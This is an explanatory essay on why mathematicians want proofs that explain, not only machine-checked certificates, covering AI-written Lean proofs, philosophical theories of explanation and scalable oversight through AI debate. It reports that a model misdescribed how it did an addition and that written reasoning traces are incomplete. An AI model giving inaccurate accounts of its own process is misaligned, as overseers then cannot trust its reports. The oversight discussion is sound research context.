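# Explanation, formal proof and debate: why people want to know why a result is true, and how questioning an outline can stand in for a full proof

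## What is the difference between a certified result and an explained one?

A mathematical proof can establish that a statement is true and also show why it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) recounts that Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Both are logically sound, but only the second kind gives the reason for the result. In practice, certainty and explanation mostly came together, because somebody had to follow the reasoning in a proof to be sure of the theorem.

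AI systems now write proofs, some millions of lines long, in languages that a machine can check, so mathematicians can be certain of a theorem before anyone has followed the argument for it. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts certified a 17-million-line proof of that conjecture about prime numbers and said they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas.

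Outside mathematics, an AI system may offer a long argument for a diagnosis or a software design. Usually no machine can check the argument, and the person who has to accept or reject the conclusion has time to read only a fraction of the reasoning. Researchers have proposed that this person question selected parts of the argument, often with a second AI system arguing against it.

### Formal proofs, certificates and informal arguments

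A formal proof is written in an exact logical language. Each line is an axiom, an assumption, or something that follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check every step. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory check the steps by hand, but generally use software because there are so many.

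That software is a proof assistant, a program in which people, and now AI systems, write formal proofs and have them checked. Mathematicians mostly use Lean. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems, which a new proof can cite without proving them again. Lean's core is a small program called the kernel. Joachim Breitner, a programmer who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that every proof must pass the kernel's check before Lean accepts it. The kernel applies rules to symbols in the same way whether they concern prime numbers or the flow of water.

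Writing formal proofs used to be slow. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A formal proof is one kind of certificate, an object that can be checked mechanically to establish that a claim is true, whether or not anyone understands it. A certificate can be as simple as the numbers 83 and 97, which show that 8,051 is not prime because their product is 8,051. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a larger example, in which an AI claims that some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a long logical formula. Finding such an assignment may be far beyond a human reviewer, but if the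 AI supplies one, the reviewer only has to substitute the values and check whether the formula comes out true.

A certificate establishes the claim exactly as written, which may differ from the claim someone had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like this theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person therefore still has to read the statement, even when a machine checks the proof.

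Most mathematics, and nearly all other reasoning, consists of informal arguments, which use ordinary and technical language and leave some steps for a competent reader to fill in. For example, a writer may say "by symmetry, the other case is the same" without working through that case. Philosophers disagree about what makes such an argument rigorous. Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, holds that no single model of informal proof accounts for everything people mean by rigour.

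Long informal arguments have an outline, a top level that gives the main subclaims and how they are supposed to yield the conclusion. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes one from his own field, the study of partial differential equations. A typical paper there of more than a hundred pages divides into five or six sub-objectives, which have little to do with one another during the work but must all fit together at the end. A specialist could take in those five or six statements in a few minutes, although the support for them fills the hundred pages.

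An explanation is an account of why a result is true. Mathematicians care about explanations enough to publish new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. In *Explanation in Mathematics*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro quotes the number theorist Fernando Gouvêa, who says that people who write such proofs are seeking understanding, since the theorem's truth is already settled. An argument in plain words does not necessarily explain its result. In 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow and supplied both a Lean proof and a version in ordinary mathematical prose. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the Lean proof left little doubt that the result was correct, but the prose was mostly incomprehensible.

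### One theorem, proved twice

The running totals of the odd numbers, starting from 1, are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, which are the squares of 1 through 6. This suggests that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². But the totals only confirm the pattern for six cases, and the claim covers infinitely many. Marquette University's mathematics department, which presents this example to beginners, warns at this point that the guess may still be wrong.

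One way to prove it is by mathematical induction, a two-part procedure for statements about all whole numbers. The first part is to check the smallest case, 1 = 1². The second is to show that if the formula holds for one number, it holds for the next. Suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². So if the formula holds for n, it holds for n + 1. Since it holds for 1, it holds for 2, therefore for 3, and so on.

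The proof is complete, and a proof assistant can check it in a few lines. But it only rearranges symbols into the right form, and D'Alessandro finds that it leaves the reader with no idea what odd numbers have to do with squares.

The other proof uses a picture. Start with one dot, and enlarge it to a bigger and bigger square by adding L-shaped borders. Below, each dot appears as a digit, and the digit gives the size of the border to which the dot belongs:

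```
7 7 7 7
5 5 5 7
3 3 5 7
1 3 5 7
```

Three dots around a single dot make a square of side 2, five more make a square of side 3, and seven more make a square of side 4. The reader can see why this pattern continues for ever. Enlarging a square of side n by one takes n dots along the top, n along the right-hand side and one in the corner. That makes 2n + 1 dots, which is always the next odd number, so adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square.

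In *Developing new picture proofs*, a study of many proofs of this theorem, Sangwin and Tanswell credit the picture to Nicomachus of Gerasa, who wrote around the year 100. They also point out that the picture and the induction both rest on the fact that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1. The two proofs therefore have nearly the same mathematical content, but they differ in what a reader can do after reading them.

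A reader who has followed the induction can be sure the formula holds for every n, and can use the same method to test proposed formulas for other sums. The reader checks that a formula starts correctly and grows by the right amount at each step. But induction doesn't help the reader find a formula in the first place.

A reader can find new formulas by altering the picture. If it starts with two dots side by side instead of one, the next border takes 4 dots and the one after that takes 6, and the shape is always a rectangle one dot longer than it is high. The first n even numbers therefore add up to n(n + 1), a formula nobody had to guess in advance. The reader can also build a cube instead of a square, covering three of its faces with a new layer each time. Starting from one small cube, the layers contain 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, and 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, which is 4³. The picture is also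 easy to remember, and a person who has forgotten the formula can recover it by redrawing the picture.

A picture doesn't explain a result just by being a picture. Sangwin and Tanswell discuss another picture, in which four copies of a staircase-shaped stack of odd rows fit together into a square of side 2n. The square has area 4n², so each staircase has area n². When they used this picture with students, it was markedly more helpful with two added sentences about what the staircases were and how they fitted together. Some philosophers also think that inductive proofs do explain. Whether a proof explains a result probably depends partly on the reader. Saf Shah (2024), in *Explanation*, a review of research on how undergraduates understand proofs, considers it plausible that one proof can explain a theorem to one student and not to another. A certificate doesn't depend on the reader in this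 way, since multiplying 83 by 97 gives the same result whoever does it.

### That it is true, why it is true, and how the AI found it

People who ask an AI system to explain its answer may want any of three things, and a good reply to one can be useless for the others.

They may want to know whether the answer is true. A certificate settles that, and without one they have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the system's past record or a partial check. They may instead want to know why it is true. The reply should then be about the subject itself, which in the example above means squares and borders. Or they may want to know how the AI arrived at the answer. That question is about the workings of a particular machine, just as "how did Nicomachus think of this?" is about Nicomachus. A pupil who added up six rows of odd numbers and noticed the squares could truthfully report how they found the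 pattern without showing why it holds or that it always does.

A language model can correctly explain why an answer is right while misreporting how it found the answer. Models learn their own ways of solving problems in training, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes these as inscrutable even to the developers. Anthropic's researchers looked inside their model Claude while it added 36 and 59. According to the technology site TechSpot, one part of the model estimated the total while another handled the final digits. Asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in school: add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1. That method explains why the sum is 95, but Claude had not used it.

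The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is not a full record either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at solving problems without writing down any steps. Even a perfect record would contain every dead end and lucky guess, and a person could read all of it and still not see why the result is true.

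The more dangerous mistake is to treat an explanation of why a result is true as evidence that it is true. A fluent explanation can be satisfying even when the result is false, so a reviewer who feels enlightened by an AI's argument still has to check it.

### An argument too long to read

Checking is the focus of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge without help. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when overseers cannot reproduce the reasoning they are assessing.

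A formal proof easily meets that requirement, but few questions allow one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that many tasks people care about have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so no automatic test captures everything that matters and a human has to judge the output. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions difficult medical diagnoses and real software engineering among the tasks where people can no longer tell whether an AI's work is right just by looking at it.

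A reviewer has one day to judge a 300-page argument. Its outline has six subclaims, each with 50 pages of support, and the conclusion needs all six. The outline seems sensible, but she only has time to study one of the six parts properly. If exactly one part contains a fatal error and she picks at random, she will miss it five times out of six, however carefully she reads. The AI that wrote the argument might be able to tell her where it is weakest, but she can hardly count on that if its training rewarded it for getting arguments accepted.

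Debate is an attempt to get this information from an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI, describes two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question before a less knowledgeable reviewer (a person, or in many experiments a weaker AI model), who decides which has won. The debaters train by competing against each other for that verdict. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds better because it is warm. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The reviewer could not have compared all the world's destinations, but a person can judge the narrower disagreement about passports. With the 300-page argument, the opponent would have to say which of the six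 subclaims fails, then which step within it, until the reviewer had perhaps a single page to read.

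## What makes a proof explain why a result is true?

Philosophers have argued for nearly fifty years about why the picture of dots explains the result and the induction doesn't. The theories of Mark Steiner, Philip Kitcher and Marc Lange have shaped most of the discussion, but all of them have known counterexamples. Other philosophers have asked instead what people can do once they understand a proof, which is easier to test.

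The odd-number theorem is one case on which to try the theories out. Another comes from the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, who takes it from the ancient mathematician Diophantus. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, 2² + 1² and 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². This always happens, and school algebra proves it, because multiplying out both sides confirms that

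(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Avigad finds that this proof leaves the result mysterious. The reader can check the right-hand side but has no idea where it came from.

His second proof uses complex numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with a number i whose square is −1. The mirror image of a + bi is a − bi, and multiplying the two gives a² + b², which mathematicians call the norm of a + bi. So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of complex numbers with whole-number parts. Since −i also squares to −1, a correct calculation stays correct if −i replaces i throughout. The mirror image of a product is therefore the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. If two sums of two squares are written as the norms of two complex numbers, their product is the norm of the product of those complex numbers, and so is also a sum of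 two squares.

### A property that can be varied

The third test case, which comes from Steiner, is the theorem that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction a/b equals it. Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterising property" of an object in the theorem, a property that nothing else in the same family has. He also required, as quoted in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), that the reader be able to see that the theorem fails when another member of the family replaces the object, and how the theorem changes as the object varies.

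If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Every prime occurs an even number of times in the prime factorization of a square, so a² contains an even number of 2s. But 2b² contains one more 2 than b² does, so it contains an odd number of 2s and cannot equal a². Replacing 2 with 4 adds two 2s instead of one, so the count stays even and the contradiction disappears, as it should, because √4 is 2. With 3 in place of 2, the argument works again by counting 3s. A reader who follows this learns that the square root of a whole number is irrational unless the number is a perfect square.

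The other test cases fit too. Only odd numbers of dots form those L-shaped borders with equal arms, and changing the shape changes the formula. In the second proof about sums of squares, replacing i with a square root of −2 changes the norm to a² + 2b², and the proof yields a new theorem about numbers of that form. For example, 3 and 11 have this form, and so does their product, 33, which is 5² + 2 × 2².

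Even so, D'Alessandro reports wide agreement that the theory fails as a general account. Steiner never defined "family" or gave a test for whether a proof can be varied in the right way. The traditional proof that √2 is irrational shows why that matters. It assumes that √2 equals a fraction in lowest terms and deduces that the top and bottom are both even, which is impossible. Steiner did not count this proof as explanatory, yet it also breaks down for 4 and works, with a small change, for 3. The only difference seems to be how easily a reader notices this.

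Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu offered a more direct counterexample from real analysis, the theory behind calculus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians recognise the proof as explanatory, but it does not fit Steiner's definition. The definition is hard to apply partly because many proofs concern arbitrary objects, which have no characterising property to vary. Erik Weber and Liza Verhoeven defend a narrower version of the theory, which applies only to questions about a contrast, such as why √2 is irrational when √4 is not. Steiner's proof answers that question well.

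### Many results from few patterns

Kitcher looked at whole bodies of knowledge instead of single proofs. People can derive some of the statements they accept from others in many ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his theory, a derivation explains its conclusion if it follows a pattern from the best way of organising these derivations. The best organisation uses few patterns of argument to reach many conclusions. Its patterns must also be strict, since a pattern loose enough to fit any argument would unify nothing.

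Counting primes does well by Kitcher's standard, because one pattern deals with every square root and with cube roots too. The argument from norms also does well. The odd-number theorem is a harder case for Kitcher. The same two-part recipe for induction proves the formulas for sums of odd numbers, even numbers, squares and cubes. Because this recipe is strict and covers a great deal, the induction should explain the odd-number theorem about as well as the picture does, but D'Alessandro thinks it explains almost nothing.

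Hafner and Mancosu found another counterexample in the study of real closed fields, number systems that share the algebraic properties of the real numbers. A general principle lets mathematicians prove certain statements for the real numbers alone and conclude that they hold in all the other systems. Few methods are more economical. But Gregory Brumfiel, who wrote a book on the subject, refused to use the principle because he thought such proofs explained nothing beyond the case of the real numbers.

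Jamie Tappenden, who is sympathetic to Kitcher, answers that counting patterns isn't enough, because they have to be the right kind, such as deep or revealing ones. That is plausible, but a theory of explanation was supposed to tell us which patterns are revealing. A better defence is that Kitcher wanted to know how a whole body of knowledge should be organised, and never designed his theory to sort individual proofs into those that explain and those that don't.

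### A match between the result and the proof

Lange argues that a proof often explains a theorem by using a feature of the problem that is of the same kind as the theorem's striking feature. His main examples of such features are symmetry, unity and simplicity.

The equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has two solutions, 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i. Whenever the fixed numbers in such an equation are real, the solutions that involve i come in mirror-image pairs like this one. Algebraic manipulation can prove it, but Lange finds the reason in the exchange of i and −i, which Avigad's second proof also uses. The exchange leaves the real numbers in the equation alone, so it turns one solution into another. The symmetry in the result comes from a symmetry in the arithmetic. (Otávio Bueno and a co-author object that it is unclear why this should count as a symmetry at all.)

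The proof of the four-colour theorem bothers mathematicians because it lacks unity. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. This single claim covers every map, but the known proof divides into 1,476 cases, checked by computer. D'Alessandro quotes the mathematician Paul Seymour, who would still like to know the "real" reason the theorem is true.

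Lange's theory gives sensible results on the test cases. Adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, produces something strikingly simple, a square, and the picture contains a square at every stage. The irrationality of √2 is striking because √4 and √9 are whole numbers, and counting prime factors shows how √2 differs from them. Avigad's second proof accounts for a family of products with one fact about norms.

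Lange also argues that a proof by induction never explains why its theorem is true. The usual induction for the odd numbers starts at n = 1 and works upwards, but a similar one could start at n = 5 and work both up and down. If the first proof explains the theorem, the case of 1 helps to explain the case of 5, and if the second does, the reverse is true. Lange thinks the proofs differ only in their starting point, so either both explain the theorem or neither does. They can't both explain it, he argues, because the explanation would then be circular. Alan Baker replies that the proofs do differ, because the one that starts at 5 has an extra part, and a proof divided into more parts may explain less.

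The main difficulty for Lange's account is results that seem dull. He holds that it makes no sense to ask why a routine calculus exercise has the answer 4, beyond asking for a proof, unless something about the result stands out. D'Alessandro objects that some facts look like accidents until somebody finds a deep reason for them. Lange could answer that a fact can become striking later. For example, 5 × 13 = 7² + 4² seems unremarkable until one notices that multiplying other sums of two squares also gives a sum of two squares. But then whether a result is striking depends partly on what the reader already knows.

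### Checking a proof and understanding it

Steiner's theory has a similar dependence, since he requires the role of the characterising property to be evident. Some philosophers have therefore started with the reader. They often quote Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people want to know that every step of a proof is correct, and also why the steps come in one order and not another.

Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, turn this remark into a definition. A person understands a proof if they can reconstruct the plan behind it. The plan is a tree that starts with the intention to prove the theorem and divides it into smaller and smaller intentions, until each can be carried out in a single inference. The reader has to work out how the tree is arranged and see, by their own reasoning, why somebody would choose each division. Checking a proof requires neither, because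 a checker only has to decide whether each inference is valid, one at a time.

Their main example is a short proof that James McKay published in 1959. It concerns groups, which are collections of moves that can be combined and undone. The group of an equilateral triangle has six moves: leaving it alone, rotating it by a third of a turn in either direction, and flipping it about any of three axes. The theorem is that if a prime p divides the number of moves in a finite group, then p also divides the number of moves that change nothing when performed p times. McKay considers all lists of p moves that together change nothing. He puts two lists in the same class if moving entries from the front of one to the back produces the other, then counts the lists in two ways. A reader can check every line and still wonder why anyone would think of using those lists.

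The answer is in McKay's introduction, which begins with the case p = 2. In the triangle's group, the two rotations undo each other and the other four moves undo themselves. In any group, the moves that don't undo themselves form pairs. If the total number of moves is even, removing these pairs leaves an even number of moves that undo themselves. The lists extend this argument to larger primes. Hamami and Morris argue that a reader who knows this can see why McKay chose the lists, although the proof is correct without it.

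On this account, the more of a proof's plan a reader has reconstructed, the better they understand the proof. The top of the tree is the proof's outline, which is easier to grasp if readers ignore the details lower down. A reader can therefore understand the outline well without having checked what supports it. The account also covers proofs by AI systems that may never have had a plan, because a reader can treat such proofs as if a rational planner had written them.

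A reader can understand a proof without understanding why the theorem is true. The induction proof for the odd numbers, for example, has a very simple plan, and most readers could reconstruct all of it without learning why the theorem holds.

### Abilities that can be tested

Avigad thinks that understanding mathematics consists in having certain abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means to say that a student understands a subject will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. In Avigad's view, a theory of understanding can leave open whether a brain, an algorithm or a neural network produces these abilities. The same tests can then be used on people and AI systems.

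In 2008 Avigad listed eleven abilities that people associate with understanding a proof. The table below draws on that list and on his more recent suggestion that someone who understands a proof can find others like it.

| Ability | Test question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the idea | Why do the odd numbers add up to squares? | Each odd number is the border that makes a square one dot wider and higher. |
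| Fill in a missing step | Why does a square of side n need 2n + 1 more dots? | It needs n along the top, n down the side and one in the corner. |
| Pick out the key step | What does the second proof about sums of squares depend on? | The norm of a product is the product of the norms. |
| Say where the proof uses a hypothesis | Why must the numbers in the equation be real for solutions to come in mirror-image pairs? | Exchanging i and −i would change the others. The equation x − i = 0 has the solution i but not −i. |
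| Adapt the proof to a variant | Do numbers of the form a² + 3b² have products of the same form? | Yes. Use a square root of −3 instead of i. |
| Work out an instance | Write 29 × 13 as a sum of two squares. | 11² + 16², from (5 + 2i)(3 + 2i). |
| Motivate a step | Why does McKay use lists of p moves? | They replace the pairs that settle the case p = 2. |

Some of these are better evidence of understanding than others. Hamami and Morris group filling in missing steps with checking a proof, and working out instances with general mathematical skill. A good student could find 11² + 16² by trial and error. Restating the idea is closer to what they mean by understanding, but a person or a language model can memorise a summary. Handling an unfamiliar variant is harder to fake.

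In *Comparative judgement, proof summaries and proof comprehension*, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2020) collected students' summaries of a proof and had experts repeatedly choose the better of two. They used these choices to score each summary.

### Do mathematicians agree?

Mejía Ramos and colleagues used the same method to find out whether mathematicians agree about which proofs are explanatory. They recruited 16 mathematicians at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University. All the proofs showed that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Each mathematician compared 20 pairs of proofs, for a total of 760 comparisons, and chose the proof in each pair that better explained why the result holds. The researchers asked them to disregard how any particular audience might receive the proofs.

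A statistical model turned the choices into scores. Two proofs with equal scores would each win half of their comparisons, and the larger the gap, the more often the higher-scoring proof would win.

| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges and factorises the equation, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 and solves for y | 1.01 |
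| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ for every other x | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Gives the elementary argument in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Uses a tool from calculus | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a block with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Approximates the solutions by computer | −2.70 |

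The mathematicians agreed closely. When the researchers split them at random into two groups and scored the proofs separately from each group's responses, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.91 between the two universities and 0.96 between pure and applied mathematicians.

These results are awkward for Lange, because nothing about the equation is especially striking, but the mathematicians had consistent views about what explained it. They also count against two common generalisations, that pictures explain and that proofs by contradiction don't. Based on the scores, mathematicians would choose the proof by contradiction over the visual one as more explanatory about 94% of the time. But the study had only one picture, and mathematicians may not have accepted it as a proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’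 disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments, and the mathematicians disagreed over whether a visual one was a proof. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the picture of dots.

Choosing the better of two proofs is also easier than deciding whether either one explains the result. The mathematicians could have agreed on the ranking even if they thought several of the proofs explained nothing.

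### Does it depend on the audience?

Some philosophers doubt that proofs explain anything in the way scientific theories do. Mark Zelcer suggests that when mathematicians call a proof explanatory, they may only mean that its style makes it clearer or more satisfying. Mejía Ramos and other colleagues found in an earlier study that mathematicians' research papers use the language of explanation about half as often as physicists' papers do. That is still fairly often, and D'Alessandro points to a 2015 collaboration whose members already knew that a certain infinite sum is zero and set out to explain why.

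More moderate sceptics accept that proofs explain, but only to particular people. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that whether a proof is explanatory depends on context. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos later proposed that a proof explains if it produces understanding in its reader.

The agreement among the 38 mathematicians doesn't refute this. They were all professionals judging simple algebra, and people with such similar training should react similarly. Mejía Ramos and colleagues point out that if explanation depends on the reader, mathematicians should agree less about specialised proofs, where their knowledge varies more.

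One of their results even supports the sceptic. The elementary and two-column proofs contain the same argument, but the scores imply that mathematicians would choose the elementary one as more explanatory about 85% of the time. If explanation depended only on the mathematical reasons in a proof, the two should have received similar scores. The researchers suspect that the extra detail in the two-column proof hindered the mathematicians. Educational psychologists have found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts, so beginners might well rank these two proofs the other way round.

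This doesn't make explanation a matter of taste. Inglis and Mejía Ramos note that people have much the same limits on memory and attention, so some ways of presenting a proof will help nearly everyone. The content of the proof matters too. If the proof of the four-colour theorem doesn't contain what all maps have in common, readers won't learn it from the 1,476 cases, however clearly someone sets them out. We can test whether a proof explains a theorem to a given reader by having them read it and then adapt it to a new case.

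## What does an explanation add once a computer has checked the proof?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Bernhard Riemann made this conjecture about prime numbers in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. When Alpöge released the proof, nobody could explain why the result is true, which makes this a good case for finding out what people still lack once they have certainty.

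The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. Below a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the formula is wrong by 130. Below a trillion, it is wrong by about 38,000 in a count of about 37.6 billion. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for a million and 1,000,000 for a trillion.

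The proof consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the files, and two independent tools had confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis exactly as already stated in Mathlib. People had also run the proof through several checking programs, written separately in different programming languages. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take a person more than six months.

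None of those checks showed why the theorem is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had guided the early work, but he said that Claude had gone far beyond him by the end and that he had yet to master much of the mathematics. Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of a newsletter on AI and science, reports that he released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The first theorem in that text began by observing that a number other than ½ is either more than ½ or less.

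Specialists had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about thirty years before a computer checked it. The AI started from that 129-page human proof and turned it into 13 million lines of code, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have a formal proof that runs to millions of lines and are looking for a shorter one that explains why the result is true.

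People started looking for an explanation at once. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked a version, posted on 25 November, that has only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two smaller estimates and one main inequality, which gives an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves. A reader can therefore follow the outline of the argument without learning why the main inequality holds.

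### A conjecture with a certificate and an explanation

Earlier in November, an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved another well-known conjecture on the third day of a run, and this time people understood the proof quickly. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that quantum computers need special structure in a problem to beat ordinary computers exponentially. More precisely, they conjectured that if the input is random and the question has a yes-or-no answer, a quantum computer usually cannot get by with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

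Aaronson and Ambainis had worked out years earlier how their conclusion would follow from a conjecture about polynomials. If a quantum computer queries the input only a few times, its chance of answering "yes" is a low-degree polynomial in the input bits. The conjecture was that if such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a large influence on it. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, substitute its value and look for the next influential one. After a moderate number of rounds, the remaining polynomial hardly varies, so the computer can guess the answer without reading the other bits.

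Somebody who knows this also knows where to look for exceptions. The argument covers most random inputs, so a quantum computer can still win by a wide margin on inputs with a rare kind of pattern. The quantum method for factoring large numbers, for example, exploits a sequence that repeats. Someone with only the certificate would know that the conjecture was true, but would still have to work out why and where to look for exceptions.

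### The argument for wanting more than certainty

The computer proof of the four-colour theorem caused a long controversy. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that he thought this had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know the theorem was true. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes, then find that a list of answers isn't what they wanted.

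In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, lists several things mathematicians want from research, including solved problems, new techniques, trained students and a better understanding of the world. In the past, solving a hard problem usually advanced most of the other goals too, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress on all of them. AI systems can now raise that number without doing much for the other goals.

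Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that correctness isn't enough to give a proof the value that mathematicians want from it. The theorem also has to be interesting to somebody, and the proof has to help people understand the subject. Combined with Thurston's and Tao's points, the argument has four steps:

1. A certificate establishes that a statement is true, and it doesn't have to do anything else.
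2. Mathematicians use proofs for other purposes too. They adapt them to new problems, find out which assumptions matter, decide what to ask next, notice that they have been asking the wrong question, and gain their own grounds for believing the result.
3. A proof serves these purposes only if people understand why the theorem is true.
4. So mathematicians who have a certified proof that nobody understands still lack much of what they wanted a proof for.

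Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is doubtful, though more convincing for some of the purposes than for others.

### Assumptions and questions

If you square any prime number greater than 3 and subtract 1, the result is always a multiple of 24. For example, 5 gives 24, 7 gives 48, 11 gives 120 and 13 gives 168. A computer can certify this theorem by checking the eight remainders that such a prime can leave after division by 24.

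The reason is that n² − 1 equals (n − 1)(n + 1). If n is odd, then n − 1 and n + 1 are neighbouring even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. One of the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3, so if n isn't, one of the other two is. The product is therefore a multiple of both 8 and 3, and so of 24.

A reader who has followed this can see that n doesn't have to be prime. It only has to avoid being a multiple of 2 or 3, so 25 works too, and 25² − 1 is 624, or 26 × 24. Software can sometimes help by pointing out an assumption that a particular proof never uses. But if the proof uses an assumption that the result doesn't need, the software won't flag it.

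The reason also suggests what to try next. The theorem's factor of 3 comes from n not being a multiple of 3, so a reader might wonder whether a higher power of n would give a factor of 5 when n isn't a multiple of 5. The fourth power does, and if n isn't a multiple of 2, 3 or 5, then n⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 240. For example, 7⁴ − 1 = 2,400.

Knowing the reason also exposes a bad question. Someone who had seen only 5, 7, 11 and 13 might spend a long time wondering what is special about primes and the number 24. Nothing is, but further checks of the original statement wouldn't reveal this, because it is true.

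Mathematicians care a lot about noticing bad questions. Weatherall and Wolfson think the most important work is often finding definitions that capture what people were trying to get at, rather than proving anything. Alpöge draws a similar lesson from his own result, and McBurnett quotes him as saying that any real difficulty shows that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, much of the proof's length comes from a poor description of the problem, and a computer can check every line without revealing this.

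In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav took this worry to its extreme by imagining a machine that could decide whether any mathematical statement is true. He predicted that it would end mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while searching for proofs. Alpöge's proof is much more useful than the single word "true" from Rav's machine would be, because people can search the Lean code for ideas and are already finding some.

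Weatherall and Wolfson add to their summary of Rav that automated theorem provers are not the kind of thing that can have new ideas. They wrote that in February 2026, and the Riemann proof has since made the claim out of date. Alpöge supplied some of the main ideas, but he credits Claude with the one he expected to astonish other mathematicians most.

### Carrying a method to a new problem

The Riemann proof also shows how useful it can be to know why an earlier theorem is true. Mathematicians had long known a similar theorem about number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Alpöge describes the new proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for that setting.

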